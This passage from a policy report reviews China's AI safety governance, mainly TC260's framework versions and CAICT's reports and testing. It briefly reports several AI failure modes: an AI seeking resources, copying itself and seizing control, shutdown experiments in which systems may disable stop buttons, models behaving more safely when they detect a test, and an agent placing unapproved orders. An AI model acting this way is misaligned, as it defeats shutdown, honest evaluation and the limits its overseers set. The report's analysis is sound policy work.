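For agents, CAICT points to a safeguard that OpenAI introduced in July 2025. When ChatGPT's agent is working in a user's email or bank account, it pauses if the user leaves, and it asks for confirmation before taking important actions that affect the outside world. The manufacturer in the earlier example could use the same kind of check.

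CAICT acknowledges two reasons why companies may not do all this. AI safety often belongs to one small department with little power over the legal, technical and business departments whose help it needs. A company that builds on somebody else's model may also know too little about the model's data and design to correct its faults, so it can only add filters afterwards.

Much of the advice remains voluntary. By the time of the report, 22 companies had signed the *AI Safety Commitments* that AIIA published in December 2024. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 examples of their practices, such as how they organise safety teams and run red-team tests. These examples are more specific than the promises in AIIA's 2019 pledge, but the companies chose what to disclose, and CAICT still wanted testing to verify the disclosures.

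### The national framework

CAICT belongs to MIIT, but the *AI Safety Governance Framework* comes from bodies that work under or with CAC, the internet regulator. TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity, released the first version on 9 September 2024. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. China's national computer emergency response centre brought together AI institutes, research bodies and companies for this version under CAC's guidance, according to the official announcement in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

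The first version has two main groups of risks, those inherent in AI and those that arise from its applications. A matching chapter then proposes technical countermeasures for each group. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) includes these combinations:

| Risk | Countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Opaque algorithms whose outputs are hard to trace | Keep improving explainability and predictability |
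| Poisoned, false or biased training data | Use accurate, diverse data from lawful sources and filter out errors |
| Foreign restrictions on chips, software and tools | Consider the security of the whole supply chain and track its flaws |
| Help for non-experts in making weapons of mass destruction | Keep sensitive weapons data out of training and trace who uses the system |
| Fake news and "cognitive warfare" | Develop technology to detect AI-generated content |

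The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which is why export controls and propaganda can appear in a list of AI safety risks. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, a translation of CAICT's 2026 report, keeps both meanings in its title. A Chinese document can therefore cover a faulty medical model, a hostile foreign government and an AI that escapes control under one heading, without ranking them by importance.

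TC260 put loss of control last among the ethical risks. It warned that AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try "to seize control from humans". The first countermeasure for ethical risks was to filter training data and verify outputs, which would help against discrimination but would do little to stop an AI seeking power.

Version 2.0 gives a better answer in a new appendix. Human control comes first in it, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment by Sheehan and Singer (2025). People should keep the final decision at critical stages, and "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" should let them stop a system in an extreme situation. The framework also made preventing loss of control one of its general principles, which Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called a "major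 leap" (China Daily, 2025). But a stop button is only useful if the system cannot disable it, and the shutdown experiments CAICT cites give some reason to think it might.

The revision added a third group, derivative risks, which includes a sharp fall in demand for traditional labour. CAICT had used the same term nine months earlier, but the term is common in Chinese writing on computer security, so TC260 may not have taken it from CAICT.

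Version 2.0 also grades risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A regulator can apply these criteria more easily than CAICT's expected losses, because they don't require estimating a probability. But they measure how much harm a system could do more than how likely that harm is.

Version 2.0 contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. One of these risks is that criminals could use them to train malicious models. Sheehan and Singer found the remedy unsatisfying because it only calls for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others.

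TC260 published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. China's internet regulator again guided the work, and the contributors included its technical centre and the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The new version has an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that its speed and direction may exceed what people can predict or control.

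### How far the framework shows official thinking

The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer call it a useful datapoint on how China's AI policy community thinks, and a possible preview of standards and regulations. They concluded that its main audience was domestic, although the first two versions came with official English translations and referred to international cooperation, which could suggest a mainly diplomatic purpose. CAC released version 2.0 during China's cybersecurity week, not at the United Nations a week later, and the first version had already led to Chinese standards. Within four months of that version's release, TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry it out, and those on labelling AI content took effect in 2025.

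Later events are consistent with their view. Version 2.0 mentioned emotional dependence on human-like AI, and CAC published draft rules on that subject three months later. In July 2026 the national standards administration approved plans for a mandatory standard on AI agent safety, as the industry newsletter *网信产业动态周报* (2026) reported. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), expects that regulators may use version 3.0 as a benchmark even though it is not mandatory.

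But a risk's inclusion in the framework does not show how much officials care about it. Version 2.0 covers nearly 30 risks, and Sheehan and Singer could not tell how the Communist Party ranks them. China had made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, and they did not expect that to change. They also judged that China still gave more weight to developing AI than to its risks, in both words and actions. The framework is therefore good evidence that officials and their advisers take loss of control seriously enough to plan for it, but much weaker evidence that they would delay a valuable system because of it.

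### The state of safety testing

Both CAICT's method and the national framework depend on tests that can measure how dangerous a system is. Sheehan and Singer warned that the science of measuring AI safety was immature everywhere, and that China lagged behind the United States in evaluating the most serious risks from advanced AI. They saw this as a serious weakness because China hopes standards and tests will let it avoid heavier regulation.

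CAICT made a similar criticism three months later. It said Chinese developers and institutes had not agreed on test methods, data or measures, so nobody could properly compare their results. It also said tests for sensitive fields such as finance and medicine covered too few situations. CAICT has an interest in this argument, since it runs a safety benchmark with AIIA that it would like others to adopt. The benchmark grew from about 500,000 test inputs in 2024 to more than a million by the 2026 report. More inputs may catch more harmful answers, but they do not stop some advanced models from behaving more safely when they detect a test, a problem CAICT itself describes.

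In September 2026, Wang Zhiwei, of CAC's technical centre, said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Under such a system, an outsider could check the manufacturer's estimate that its ordering agent would place six unapproved orders a year. CAICT's 2024 method would let the manufacturer make that estimate on its own.
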